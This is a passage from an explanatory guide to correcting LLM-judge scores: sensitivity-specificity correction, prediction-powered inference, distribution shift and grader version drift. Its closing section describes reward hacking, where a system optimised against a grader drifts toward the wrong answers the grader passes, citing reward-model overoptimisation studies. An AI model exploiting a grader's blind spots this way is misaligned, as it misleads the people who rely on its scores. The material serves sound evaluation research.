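The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's *J*. It is the rate at which the grader passes correct answers minus the rate at which it passes incorrect ones. Dividing by *J* magnifies any error in the pass rate. When *J* is 0.6, an error of one percentage point in the pass rate becomes 1.7 points in the corrected score, and when *J* is 0.1 it becomes 10 points. If *J* is zero, the grader passes correct and incorrect answers equally often, so its pass rate contains no information about the true score.

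Some real judges come close to this. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a study from the National University of Singapore in which 14 language models judged feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The models recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge at exactly those two figures has a *J* of 0.21, so the correction multiplies errors almost fivefold. Such a judge should pass 75% of the feedback even if all of it is invalid, and if chance lowered the pass rate to 70%, the formula would give an impossible score of −24%.

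Combining the judges gave better results. A majority vote of the 14 judges left a maximum error of 14.8% in the estimated scores. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges rejected it reduced the maximum error to 2.8%. A regression that modelled each judge's error rates reduced it to 1.2%, but needed about 200 hours of human annotation.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a small *J* can widen a confidence interval until it covers every possible score. Two judges read a model's reasoning on multiple-choice questions, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the right option. For biology answers by Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, the judge Mistral Large had a *J* of only 0.09. The model's true accuracy was 77%, but with labels for a third of the 717 questions, the formula gave an estimate of 58% and a 95% confidence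 interval from 0% to 100%.

### Uncertainty in the corrected score

A corrected score has two sources of sampling error, because the team estimates the pass rate from one sample and the grader's error rates from another. Lee and colleagues include both in the confidence interval. Let *p* be the pass rate on *n* graded answers, *s*₁ the sensitivity measured on *m*₁ correct answers, and *s*₀ the specificity measured on *m*₀ incorrect ones. Then:

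variance = [*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + (1 − θ)² × *s*₀(1 − *s*₀) ÷ *m*₀ + θ² × *s*₁(1 − *s*₁) ÷ *m*₁] ÷ *J*²

The 95% interval is the corrected score plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance. (Lee and colleagues also make small adjustments that matter mainly when there are few labels.)

Suppose the grader in the example passes 580 of 1,000 answers. People label another 200 answers, drawn at random from the same source, and find 90 correct and 110 incorrect. The grader passed 81 of the 90 and failed 77 of the 110, which gives the sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 70%. The corrected score is 47%, with an interval from about 36% to 57%. Treating the grader as error-free would have given a score of 58% with an interval from 55% to 61%, which is too high and far too narrow.

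Lee and colleagues found the same problem in simulations of a judge with these error rates. They tested 21 true scores, each with 1,000 graded answers and 200 labels, and repeated every case 10,000 times. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true score, except at a few true scores where the bias was small. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

Grading more answers does little to narrow the interval. In the example, it would still be about 18 points wide with an unlimited number of graded answers, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels. Lee and colleagues mention an unusually easy case in which about 200 labels give an interval under 10 points wide. Their judge has the same error rates and passes 30% of answers, which is the share it would pass if every answer were wrong. The corrected score is therefore zero, and they cut off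 the part of the interval below zero.

They also offer a rule for dividing labels between correct and incorrect answers. After a small pilot, perhaps ten of each, the team puts more labels where they will reduce the uncertainty most. For the grader in the example, the rule gives 111 incorrect answers and 89 correct ones, almost the same split as the random sample. The rule helps more when a validation set has an arbitrary split, such as half and half. The team may have to label extra answers to follow it, since they don't know which answers are incorrect until they check them.

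The team would have got a more precise estimate here by labelling 200 answers and ignoring the grader. People found 45% of them correct, with an interval of 38% to 52%, which is narrower than the interval around the corrected score. To get an interval 10 points wide, the team would need about 650 labels with this correction, even if the grader scored unlimited answers, but only about 380 without the grader.

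Lee and colleagues work out when the correction does better than human labels alone, assuming unlimited grading and many labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction can help only if both are above about 85%. If both are 90%, it helps when the true score is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' responses, met the condition for the correction to help, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

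### Prediction-powered inference

Rogan and Gladen's formula makes poor use of the labels. It takes the grader's error rates from them but ignores the fact that 45% of the labelled answers were correct, which is itself a good estimate of the score. *Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, uses that information. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many cheap machine predictions. For averages, it is the same as an older method from survey sampling called the difference estimator. With a grader, it works as follows:

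1. The grader scores every answer.
2. People label a random subset.
3. On that subset, the team subtracts the average human score from the average grader score, which gives the grader's average error.
4. The team subtracts this error from the grader's average score on the remaining answers.

In symbols, with *n* labelled answers and *N* others:

estimate = (average grader score on the *N* answers) − (average of grader score − human score on the *n* answers)

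In the example, the grader passed 114 of the 200 labelled answers, or 57%, and people passed 45%. The grader's average error is 12 points, so the estimate is 58% − 12% = 46%. The variance is:

variance = (variance of grader score − human score) ÷ *n* + (variance of grader score) ÷ *N*

The first term usually matters most, because *N* is much larger than *n*. PPI therefore improves on human labels alone when the difference between the grader's score and the human score varies clearly less from answer to answer than the human score does. A grader that is always exactly 12 points too high would be ideal, since subtracting 12 would correct every score.

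When verdicts are pass or fail, even an accurate grader may not improve the score's precision. Suppose 95% of a model's answers are correct, so the variance of the human verdicts is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. A grader that wrongly passes 3% of all the answers and wrongly fails another 3% is right 94% of the time and has an average error of zero. But the difference between its verdicts and the human ones has a variance of 0.06. Because this is larger than 0.0475, prediction-powered inference (PPI) would give a less precise score than the human labels do on their own.

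### Giving the grader a weight

The PPI estimate can be rearranged to start from the human labels. People found 45% of the labelled answers correct. The grader passed 58% of the other answers but only 57% of the labelled ones, which suggests that the labelled sample was slightly worse than average. Ordinary PPI adds that whole point to the 45%. A tuned version, introduced in *PPI++* (2023), adds only part of it:

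estimate = average human score + λ × (grader average on the *N* answers − grader average on the *n* answers)

If λ is 0, this uses the human labels alone, and if λ is 1, it is ordinary PPI. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the grader is biased. The choice of λ affects only the precision, and the best value is:

λ = covariance of grader and human scores ÷ [(1 + *n* ÷ *N*) × variance of grader score]

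The covariance measures how much the two scores rise and fall together, so a grader whose scores closely track people's scores gets more weight. In the example, λ is about 0.51. The table compares the methods on the same 1,200 answers.

| Method | Estimated score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 58.0% | ±3.1 points |
| Sensitivity-specificity correction | 46.7% | ±10.4 points |
| Human labels alone | 45.0% | ±6.9 points |
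| PPI | 46.0% | ±6.9 points |
| Tuned PPI | 45.5% | ±5.8 points |

The same order holds beyond this example. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that in large samples PPI is more precise than the sensitivity-specificity correction unless the judge is perfect. They also show that for pass-or-fail verdicts, tuned PPI is as precise as any standard method can be with the same data. In their simulations, with 2,000 answers and 20 to 200 labels, tuned PPI typically gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than ordinary PPI. For a judge with 60% sensitivity and 60% specificity, the sensitivity-specificity correction gave intervals about ten times as wide as those of tuned PPI.

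Tuned PPI also works much better with a poor judge. As *J* approaches zero, so does λ, and the method relies increasingly on the human labels. On the Gemma biology answers, the older formula's interval ran from 0% to 100%. Fiedler's tuned estimate was 81%, with an interval from 76% to 86% that contained the true value.

An advantage of the older formula is that its labels don't have to come from the answers being scored. Lee and colleagues point out that it remains unbiased when the share of correct answers changes, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. PPI can become biased in that situation. But a judge's error rates may differ between the models being compared, and Fiedler found that reusing the rates measured on one model for another could rank the two in the wrong order.

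### When correction is worse than human labels alone

The guarantee in *PPI++* that its intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data" holds only as the number of labels becomes large, and people are most likely to want help from a grader when they have few labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes small samples, where tuned PPI has to estimate λ from the same few labels that it uses for the score. A bad estimate of λ adds error, and if the grader is weak, this outweighs the benefit of using it.

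They show that tuned PPI beats human labels alone only if the correlation between grader and human scores is greater than 1 ÷ √(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of human labels. This assumes that scores follow a normal distribution and that the grader has scored unlimited answers. The correlation must be above 0.33 with 11 human labels and above 0.10 with 102. Pass-or-fail verdicts need a more complicated formula, but the pattern is similar.

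Small samples also make the confidence intervals misleading. The usual formula treats λ as known, so the interval for tuned PPI is always narrower than the one from human labels, even when the estimate is less accurate. Mani and colleagues tested this on protein structure data, using predictions whose correlation with the true values was 0.81. With 20 labels, the intervals contained the true average only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the labels alone.

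One remedy is *cross-fitting*. The team splits the labels in half, estimates λ from one half and the score from the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. This removes the bias and brings the intervals' coverage closer to the stated level, but each λ comes from half as many labels. For normally distributed scores, the required correlation rises to 1 ÷ √(*n* ÷ 2 − 2), or 0.35 with 20 labels.

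Graders that return a number can cause trouble with larger samples too, if their scale doesn't match the human one. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports tests on two public benchmarks in which ordinary PPI with raw scores did considerably worse than ignoring the scores. In one, the reward model ArmoRM scored answers to mathematics problems. Its scores had a mean squared error of 0.47 as predictions of whether an answer was correct, compared with 0.25 for guessing 0.5 every time. But the scores rose with correctness, and rescaling them with 100 labels reduced the error to 0.20.

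Rescaling a grader's scores can't help if they add little information to the human labels. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) audited LLM judges used to measure AI performance on occupational tasks. Intervals that used the judges' scores were about 2% to 12% wider than those from human labels alone, and tuning the weight given to the scores brought no consistent improvement. The judges also predicted the human ratings no better than a simple model based on word frequencies in the responses.

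A comparison of correction methods can easily miss that none of them improves on the human labels alone, as Chen and colleagues' test on real votes shows. They took three sets of 414 to 494 Chatbot Arena contests between Claude Opus 4 and another model, used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges, and kept 10% of the human votes as labels. Over 1,000 random splits, the average width of the 90% intervals was 0.76 to 0.96 for the sensitivity-specificity correction, 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI and 0.27 to 0.30 for tuned PPI. With win rates near 50%, the standard formula gives a width of about 0.24 to 0.26 for the 41 to 49 human votes alone, so the judges seem to have added nothing. This is unsurprising, since *J* was between 0.14 and 0.46 for these judges.

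### How many human labels are enough

A useful way to express the benefit is to ask how many human labels would give the same precision without the grader. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives this formula for tuned PPI, where *ρ* is the correlation between grader and human scores:

effective labels = labels ÷ [1 − *ρ*² × (1 − labels ÷ all answers)]

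In the example, *ρ*² is about 0.37, so the 200 labels give an estimate about as precise as 288 labels would without the grader. Running the grader on 1,200 answers therefore saves the team from collecting about 88 more labels.

The formula also helps estimate how many human labels to collect. Without an automated grader, estimating a score near 50% to within 5 points takes about 385 human labels. If the grader also scores a very large number of answers, the team needs about 308 human labels when *ρ*² is 0.2, and 231 when it is 0.4. Halving the number requires a *ρ*² of 0.5, or a correlation of 0.71. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides software for similar calculations and warns that planners who treat a grader's verdicts as human labels will collect too few real ones.

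Arawjo's software, evalstats, applies PPI to nine common statistical tests for differences between groups. To check the corrected tests, Arawjo ran about 3.68 million simulated trials with no real difference between groups, varying the judge's bias, its random errors and the number of labels. A test at the usual 5% threshold should give a false positive in 5% of such trials. The corrected tests stayed close to 5%, while tests on raw judge scores often had far higher false positive rates.

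The software does not report corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels per condition, and Arawjo recommends at least 30. The minimum is a practical cutoff, based loosely on the simulations and on earlier evidence that PPI does badly with very few labels, and meeting it doesn't guarantee a precise answer. Arawjo also suggests aiming for a *ρ*² of at least 0.4, which made the labels as useful as about one and a half times as many, and abandoning the judge if *ρ*² is below 0.2.

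A judge can agree closely with people and still need correction. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a strongly biased judge had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, which researchers often call "almost perfect", yet tests on its raw verdicts falsely detected a difference about 37% of the time. A small bias in favour of one group can look like a real difference once the judge has scored enough answers.

Arawjo demonstrates this with 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics. Trained raters had found no significant difference in quality between the topics (*p* = 0.47). The average score of six LLM judges agreed well with the raters (weighted kappa of 0.66 on a labelled sample) but differed significantly between topics (*p* = 0.0002). After correction with 30 labels per topic, the difference was no longer significant (*p* = 0.31). Across 300 random selections of essays to label, the corrected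 analysis produced a false finding 3.7% of the time. Analysing the human labels alone produced false findings equally often, but adding the judges' scores made the estimates more precise, as if about 47 essays per topic had been labelled instead of 30.

These results hold only if people label a random sample of the answers and the team doesn't use those labels to improve the judge's prompt. If the team rewrites the prompt until the judge agrees with the labels, the judge will make fewer mistakes on the labelled answers than on the others, and the correction will be too small.

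### What correction leaves unchanged

Correction makes an average more accurate but doesn't fix individual verdicts. In the example, 33 of the 114 labelled answers that the grader passed (29%) were incorrect. The team can expect a similar share of the 580 passes in the main sample to be incorrect, but they can't tell which ones from the corrected score.

A correction based on a grader's average error could be right for the whole sample but wrong for smaller groups within it. For example, a grader might be too generous with history answers and too strict with chemistry answers. Correcting each subject's score would require ground-truth labels for enough randomly chosen answers in that subject.

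Correction also can't remove mistakes in the reference standard. Suppose a model's true score is 40%, and the human labellers pass every correct answer but also 10% of the incorrect ones. They then label 46% of the answers as correct. With enough labels, every correction in the table will converge to 46%, with a narrow interval that excludes the true score.

If the team knows the labellers' error rates, it can apply Rogan and Gladen's formula to the human labels as well. Here their sensitivity is 100% and their specificity is 90%, so the true score is (0.46 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (1 + 0.90 − 1) = 40%. A similar calculation in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) recovers the judge's true error rates, but only if the judge and the labellers make their mistakes independently. To measure the labellers' error rates, someone has to check a sample of their labels against a better standard.

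## When does past accuracy carry over to new cases?

The corrections in the previous section work best when people label a random sample of the answers the team wants to score. More often, a team validates a grader and then uses it on answers produced later. Its measured accuracy carries over if the old and new cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that any case in the validation set could just as easily have been one of the later ones. The validation set is then in effect a random sample of all the cases, and the usual confidence intervals apply. A team that collects 1,200 answers and picks 200 at random to label has guaranteed this for the other 1,000, but not for answers that arrive next month.

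David Hume argued that past cases can't prove anything about future ones, because any argument that the future will resemble the past already assumes that it will. This *problem of induction* affects all measurement equally, so it gives no reason to distrust one grader more than another. The *reference-class problem*, which John Venn discussed, is more useful in practice. A single answer belongs to many classes, such as chatbot answers, biology answers, and biology answers from one particular model, and a grader may have a different error rate in each. The narrowest class is usually the most relevant, but it also has the fewest labelled examples. Treating old and new cases as exchangeable assumes that the chosen class is narrow enough for the same error rate to apply to both.

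### Ways the cases can change

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a team used to validate a grader and the cases the team then grades with it. The table also includes two changes to the measurement itself, which have the same effect.

| What changes | Example | What happens to the old results |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of cases | A weaker model gives fewer correct answers | Sensitivity and specificity may still hold, but overall agreement changes |
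| The difficulty | Questions move from school to olympiad mathematics | Wrong answers may be harder to spot, so specificity may fall |
| The model being graded | A new model makes more plausible mistakes | The validation set contains few mistakes of that kind |
| The criterion | Someone rewrites the rubric | The old labels answer a different question |
| The grader | A provider updates the model behind it | The old error rates belong to a different grader |

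(Training a system against its grader can cause several of these at once, as the next section explains.)

A change in the mix of correct and incorrect answers can change how often a grader's passes are right, even when it makes mistakes at the same rates as before. With the grader in the first example, 88% of passes were right when 60 of the 100 answers were correct, but only 54% were right when 20 were correct.

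Lee and colleagues noted that a changed mix of right and wrong answers can also bias ordinary PPI, though not the sensitivity-specificity correction. Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and the labeled answers used to check it come from a model that is right 25% of the time. The grader passes 45% of that model's answers, 20 points too many. On a new model that is right 50% of the time, it passes 60%, only 10 points too many. PPI still subtracts 20 points and estimates the new model's accuracy at 40%, while the sensitivity-specificity correction gives the true 50%.

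### How a shift can reverse a ranking

The sensitivity-specificity correction loses this advantage if the grader's error rates differ between models. Suppose model A is right 50% of the time and model B 60%. The grader passes 90% of correct answers from either model. Its specificity is 90% on B but only 60% on A, perhaps because A's mistakes are more fluent. Their pass rates are:

A: 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 65%

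B: 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 58%

The grader scores A, the worse model, 7 points higher than B. A team that had validated the grader only on B might correct both scores using B's error rates. This would give B its true score of 60% but raise A to about 69%, increasing A's false lead to almost 9 points. Labelling 100 of A's answers would expose the problem. About 50 would be incorrect, and the grader would pass about 20 of those instead of the 5 expected from B's error rates.

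Fiedler found a real case of a judge reversing the ranking of two models, in the biology questions described earlier. Gemma 3 12B was right on 76.6% of the test questions and Qwen 2.5 7B on 71.8%, but the judge, Mistral Large, passed 69.9% of Gemma's answers and 82.6% of Qwen's. Correcting both scores with the judge's error rates on Qwen widened Qwen's apparent lead to 33 points. Tuned PPI, using labeled answers from both models, put Gemma ahead but exaggerated its lead from 4.8 points to about 14.

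Here the judge differed mainly in sensitivity, passing 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Some of this gap may not be error, because the judge assessed whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, while the reference standard checked only the final answer. If Gemma more often reached the right option through poor reasoning, a good judge would fail more of its correct answers. Either way, the error rates measured on Qwen did not apply to Gemma.

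### Transfer to newer models

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges trained on older models' answers can grade newer models' answers. They trained three open models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, to pick the correct answer from pairs in which only one was right. On olympiad-style mathematics, every judge trained on answers from weaker, mostly older models did worse on answers from stronger ones.

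That drop could mean that the judges were out of date, but a stronger model's mistakes may also be harder for any judge to spot. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers graded those answers more accurately in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points, so unfamiliarity caused at least part of the drop. These retrained judges were also about as accurate on the older answers as judges trained on those answers, so updating a judge is fairly safe.

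Nearly all the judges also did worse on new questions than on new answers to questions they had seen in training. A validation set that reuses training questions will therefore overstate accuracy on new questions, even if every answer in it is new. These judges were trained specifically for grading, and a general-purpose model with a grading prompt may behave differently.

### Transfer across subjects and languages

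In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) studied judges that give the probability that an answer is correct. These probabilities are often too high or too low, but labelled examples make it possible to rescale them. Afrin and Shihab fitted a rescaling in one subject and applied it in another, for 1,176 combinations of judge, answering model and pair of subjects. The eight subjects included mathematics, programming and summarising.

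A rescaling borrowed from another subject did harm in 34% of transfers, compared with 9% for a simple rescaling fitted to 16 labels from the new subject. The difference in the answering model's accuracy between the two subjects poorly predicted which transfers would fail. Its correlation with failure was 0.25, with an interval that included zero, and fell to 0.09 when a second model wrote the answers. Most of the judges were small and each subject had only 40 questions, so the exact rates may not hold for today's best models. The results still support collecting a few labels from the new subject before relying on a larger set from another.

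Signals from inside a model can also become less accurate on new cases. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) trained a program to predict from a judge's internal activity whether its verdict was right. The program became less accurate in all six transfers between two mathematics datasets. In five of them, the judge's stated confidence was a better predictor of whether the verdict was right. The experiment changed the numerical precision and the answer length along with the dataset, so the new questions may not be the only cause of the drop.

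A grader's accuracy can carry over to new cases when the criterion stays much the same. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) describes judges that score counselling sessions on established questionnaires, and a separate formula that converts those scores into a predicted expert rating. The three sets of sessions use related questionnaires, which probably helps because a good session means roughly the same thing in each.

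The evidence on languages is mixed. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Fu and Liu of five judges in 25 languages. Agreement averaged about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, and was lower still in languages with little training data. *IndicSafe* (2026) found that GPT-4o's safety verdicts had an average kappa of 0.63 with human annotators across South Asian languages, on a sample of 3,000 outputs. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tasks differ and Fu and Liu's figure measures consistency rather than agreement with humans.

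The choice of judge can matter more than the language of the conversations. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) had five judges rank nine systems and compared each ranking with one based on human votes. The rank correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.94 for English conversations and from 0.17 to 0.89 for other languages.

Many researchers don't check this. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used LLM judges in such settings and finds that most relied on a single judge, often without adequate human validation. Expert annotators are also hardest to find in these languages.

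Prompts designed to get harmful answers from a model can also distort its writing, so the outputs differ further from those a safety judge was tested on. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with human labels on outputs from five kinds of attack on four models, and found accuracy close to chance. However, people labelled only outputs that another automated judge had flagged as harmful. This left out plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so accuracy on all the outputs would probably be much higher. The result is most relevant for counting successful attacks, since those counts come from the flagged outputs.

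A grader's accuracy may transfer poorly partly because the grader can match human labels without assessing what people care about. Chen and colleagues built simple programs that used only the surface form of answers. These programs reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67% of the human votes in MT-Bench. A judge could use the same surface features and score well wherever better answers also look better. Its accuracy would then fall on a model that writes polished wrong answers.

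### Changes in the grader itself

Many teams use a grader hosted by another company, which can change it. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve LLM judges score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points, while replacing Amazon's Nova Lite with Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125. All five version changes tested shifted the scores by more than chance could explain.

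If a school switched to the newer Sonnet for grading, its pupils' writing scores would drop sharply even if their writing hadn't changed. Correlation with human scores was similar for the old version (0.51) and the new one (0.53), so a school couldn't detect the problem from correlation alone. Weighted kappa, which also takes into account how far apart the scores are, fell from 0.36 to 0.25.

These were announced changes between models with different names. They show how large the effect of an unannounced change could be, but not how often providers make one. During Sunkavalli's study, one judge, the older Sonnet 4, became unavailable when its provider restricted access.

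Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, tested whether a hosted model gives the same results when sent the same requests again. They had planned to study something else, but they had set minimum levels of repeatability in advance, and both of their attempts fell short. In the first attempt, a model read part of each of four solutions to an arithmetic problem and estimated the probability that each would end in the right answer. When they repeated the requests in the same session, the median rank correlation between the old and new orderings was 0.40, below the 0.90 they had required.

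The estimates themselves were much steadier, moving by a median of 0.7 percentage points. The rankings changed because many of the solutions were practically tied. In 84% of the problems, the four solutions were all correct or all incorrect, and the two closest estimates typically differed by less than a billionth, so tiny fluctuations were enough to reorder them. The figure of 0.40 therefore reflects the difficulty of ranking nearly equal solutions. Rankings of clearly good answers against clearly bad ones should be more stable.

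The second attempt used a judge that ranked ten solutions at once. Zhu and Zhang resent 100 requests unchanged the next day. The judge returned exactly the same ranking for 78 of them and the same first choice for 95, and it kept 98.6% of pairs in the same order. Its rankings varied from one request to the next, with no measurable drift. Zhu and Zhang had first attributed the changes to the overnight wait, but when they repeated the test several times a day on two days, the median share of identical rankings was 80.5% within a day and 80.0% between days.

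If a grader was just as erratic during validation, its measured error rates already include that inconsistency and can carry over to new cases. If the grader has undergone a lasting change since then, those rates are obsolete. Zhu and Zhang's results provide good evidence of erratic grading but little evidence of lasting change.

Zhu and Zhang found similar variation at four providers, with median agreement between 74% and 88%. This may be partly because shared servers process many users' requests together, which slightly changes the arithmetic. When they ran a model on their own server, with software designed to prevent this, 1.3% of rankings changed when the server was quiet and 10.8% when it was busy. They couldn't establish whether the commercial services varied for the same reason.

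Switching to another judge is a bigger change than running the same one again. *Pinned and Still Unstable* tested 15 expected results about which of two models is better. Twelve held up with the main judge, but only eight held up with every judge.

### Remedies and what they assume

If only the mix of cases has changed, *stratified validation* can correct for it. The team measures the grader's error rate in each group of cases, then averages the rates, weighting each by the group's share of the new cases. For example, a grader that misjudges 4% of short answers and 20% of long ones has an overall error rate of 7.2% when 80% of answers are short, but 15.2% when only 30% are. This works if the rates within each group stay the same and the groups capture the differences that affect the grader's accuracy.

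*Importance weighting* does the same for differences that don't divide neatly into groups. Each validation case gets a weight equal to how common such cases are in the new use divided by how common they were in the validation set:

new error rate = average of (weight × error) over the validation set

In the example, short answers get a weight of 0.30 ÷ 0.80 = 0.375, and long ones get 0.70 ÷ 0.20 = 3.5. Weighting makes the estimate less precise because a few heavily weighted cases dominate it. With 100 labels, 80 of them on short answers, the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 39 equally weighted labels.

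Afrin and Shihab prove that exact weights give the right answer under two conditions. Cases that look the same must be equally likely to be correct in both settings, and every kind of new case must also appear among the old ones. In practice, people have to estimate the weights. Afrin and Shihab estimated theirs from the words in the questions. This worked in artificial tests but not between real subjects, evidently because the words didn't capture what made the subjects different.

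They also prove that no method can guarantee good probabilities in a new setting from unlabelled cases alone. For example, a judge might give 0.8 to every answer in two new subjects whose answers look alike, even though half the answers are correct in one subject and all are correct in the other. Any single replacement for the 0.8 would be at least 25 percentage points off in one of the subjects, and the team would need labels to find out which subject it has.

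In a *fresh audit*, people regularly label a random sample of the outputs the grader is currently scoring. The sample includes outputs the grader failed, because an audit of passes alone can't measure sensitivity. The only similarity this assumes between old and new cases is that conditions stay the same until the next audit. This also works only if people can judge the outputs accurately.

A team can check for changes in the grader with less work by scoring the same fixed set of items at intervals. Sunkavalli calculated that scoring 20 essays with both the old and new versions would usually have caught four of the five version changes, though the smallest, a drop of 19 points, would have required about 100. Recalibrating the new version on 100 essays with human scores removed almost all of the false 133-point decline on average. But a fixed set can't reveal changes in the outputs being graded,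 because its items stay the same, so a team also needs random audits.

Freezing the grader's version prevents some changes in its behavior. Zhu and Zhang note that a dated model name may fix the model's parameters but not the software that runs them, and Anthropic's documentation warns of "minor differences in observable behavior". A provider can also withdraw the version, as happened to Sunkavalli. Running an open model on one's own hardware gives more control. Neither option helps when the outputs being graded differ from those used to validate the grader.

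*Conformal* methods use exchangeability to guarantee limits on error rates. Suppose a team wants the grader to pass at most 5% of incorrect answers. It sorts the grader's scores for 99 incorrect answers from lowest to highest and passes only answers that score above the 95th. If a new incorrect answer is exchangeable with those 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The probability that it lands in the top five and passes is therefore at most 5%. *Risk control* extends this idea to other kinds of loss, such as the average severity of mistakes.

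The guarantee holds for any grader, however bad, although a bad one will fail most of the correct answers too. It covers only the average over all incorrect answers, so the share that pass could be 1% in history and 20% in chemistry. It no longer holds if a new model's mistakes tend to score higher than the old ones did. Importance weights can adjust for some shifts, under the same conditions as before.

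Teams also need to decide in advance what will trigger a new validation. *Dear Algo* (2026), which describes a search and recommendation system, treats validation as covering a whole configuration: the model version, prompt, rubric, scale, decoding settings and pass threshold. Changing any of these is a reason to revalidate. Even rewording a rubric can matter. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the rubrics, the order of the judges from harshest to most lenient stayed much the same for the Portuguese rubric (rank correlation 0.89), but less so for the English one (0.56).

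Changes in the outputs are another reason to check the grader again, most obviously when a new model produces them. An unexpected jump in the pass rate is also a warning, but a steady pass rate is weak evidence that nothing has changed. If a new model gives fewer correct answers but makes more convincing mistakes, the pass rate can stay the same.

### Outputs that nobody can check

All of these remedies eventually depend on someone establishing some correct verdicts. That may be impossible for a plan whose effects would take decades to appear, or for an argument that no available expert can assess. Afrin and Shihab's proof is especially discouraging in these cases, because a team can't solve the problem by collecting labels, as it could in an ordinary new subject. Any estimate of the grader's accuracy then depends on an untested assumption about how its errors change from outputs that can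 be checked to outputs that can't.

Researchers have tried to study this with tasks whose answers they know but withhold from the model. Singh and colleagues mention work on *easy-to-hard generalisation*, which tests whether training on easier tasks carries over to harder ones, and on *weak-to-strong generalisation*, which tests whether a strong model can learn well from a weaker model's labels. Good results would show that models can sometimes go beyond the supervision they received. But researchers can score these experiments only because they know the answers to the hard tasks, so applying the results to tasks whose answers nobody can check is a further extrapolation.

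Singh and colleagues' experiment is a small-scale version of the same problem, and its results are not encouraging. Judges trained on weaker models' answers did worse on stronger models' answers, and fixing this required new answers with known verdicts, which would be unavailable in the full-scale case.

A team can test its extrapolation on tasks whose answers it can check. It could sort these tasks by difficulty, measure the grader's accuracy on the easier levels, and predict its accuracy on the hardest level before looking at that level's labels. If accuracy falls from 97% to 94% to 91% over three levels, the team would probably predict 88% for the fourth. Finding 70% would show that the trend can't be trusted. Finding 88% would give some support for extrapolating one level further, but much less for extrapolating five, because accuracy might drop suddenly once the problems are too hard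 for the grader to solve itself.

Another option is to record the grader's verdicts on questions that people cannot check yet but will be able to settle later, such as forecasts and unproved mathematical claims. The questions that people manage to settle are probably easier than the rest, though, so this test is likely to overstate the grader's accuracy.

Where possible, it is better to ask for output in a form that someone can check, such as a formal proof in Lean. For mathematics and some software, this avoids extrapolating from a grader's past accuracy. Nobody knows how to make a long-term economic plan checkable in this way, and a grader's good record on exam answers is little reason to trust its verdict on such a plan.

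## What happens when a system is optimised against its grader?

Optimising a system against a grader means using the grader's scores to train the system or choose which outputs or versions to keep. Whatever the grader passes becomes more common, including the wrong answers it misses. The distribution shifts in the previous section could make a grader more or less accurate, but optimisation pushes the cases towards the grader's mistakes, so an error rate measured beforehand may soon stop applying.

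### How selection changes the cases

Suppose a grader passes 20% of wrong answers. A team has a model write 16 answers to each question and keeps one that the grader passes. On a question that is too hard for the model, all 16 answers are wrong. If each has an independent 20% chance of passing, at least one will pass about 97% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁶). The grader is as accurate as before on a randomly chosen answer, but the team now has an approved wrong answer to almost every hard question.

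If the team then trains the model on the answers that passed, the model learns to write more answers like them. The kinds of wrong answer that the grader passes become more common, and the 20% figure no longer holds even for a randomly chosen answer.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used programming problems to measure the effect of selection alone. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and judged them without running them. Hidden unit tests supplied the ground truth. The judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points higher than the share of programs that worked when there was a single program per problem, and 59 points higher when that program was the one the judge chose from the 16. The share that worked rose only from 27% to 29%, so nearly all of the apparent improvement was false.

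Researchers knew about this problem before LLM judges became common. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they optimised a language model against a small reward model, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's rose at first and then fell. Later studies cited by Zhou found that combining several reward models reduced this over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it.

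### Gains from noise alone

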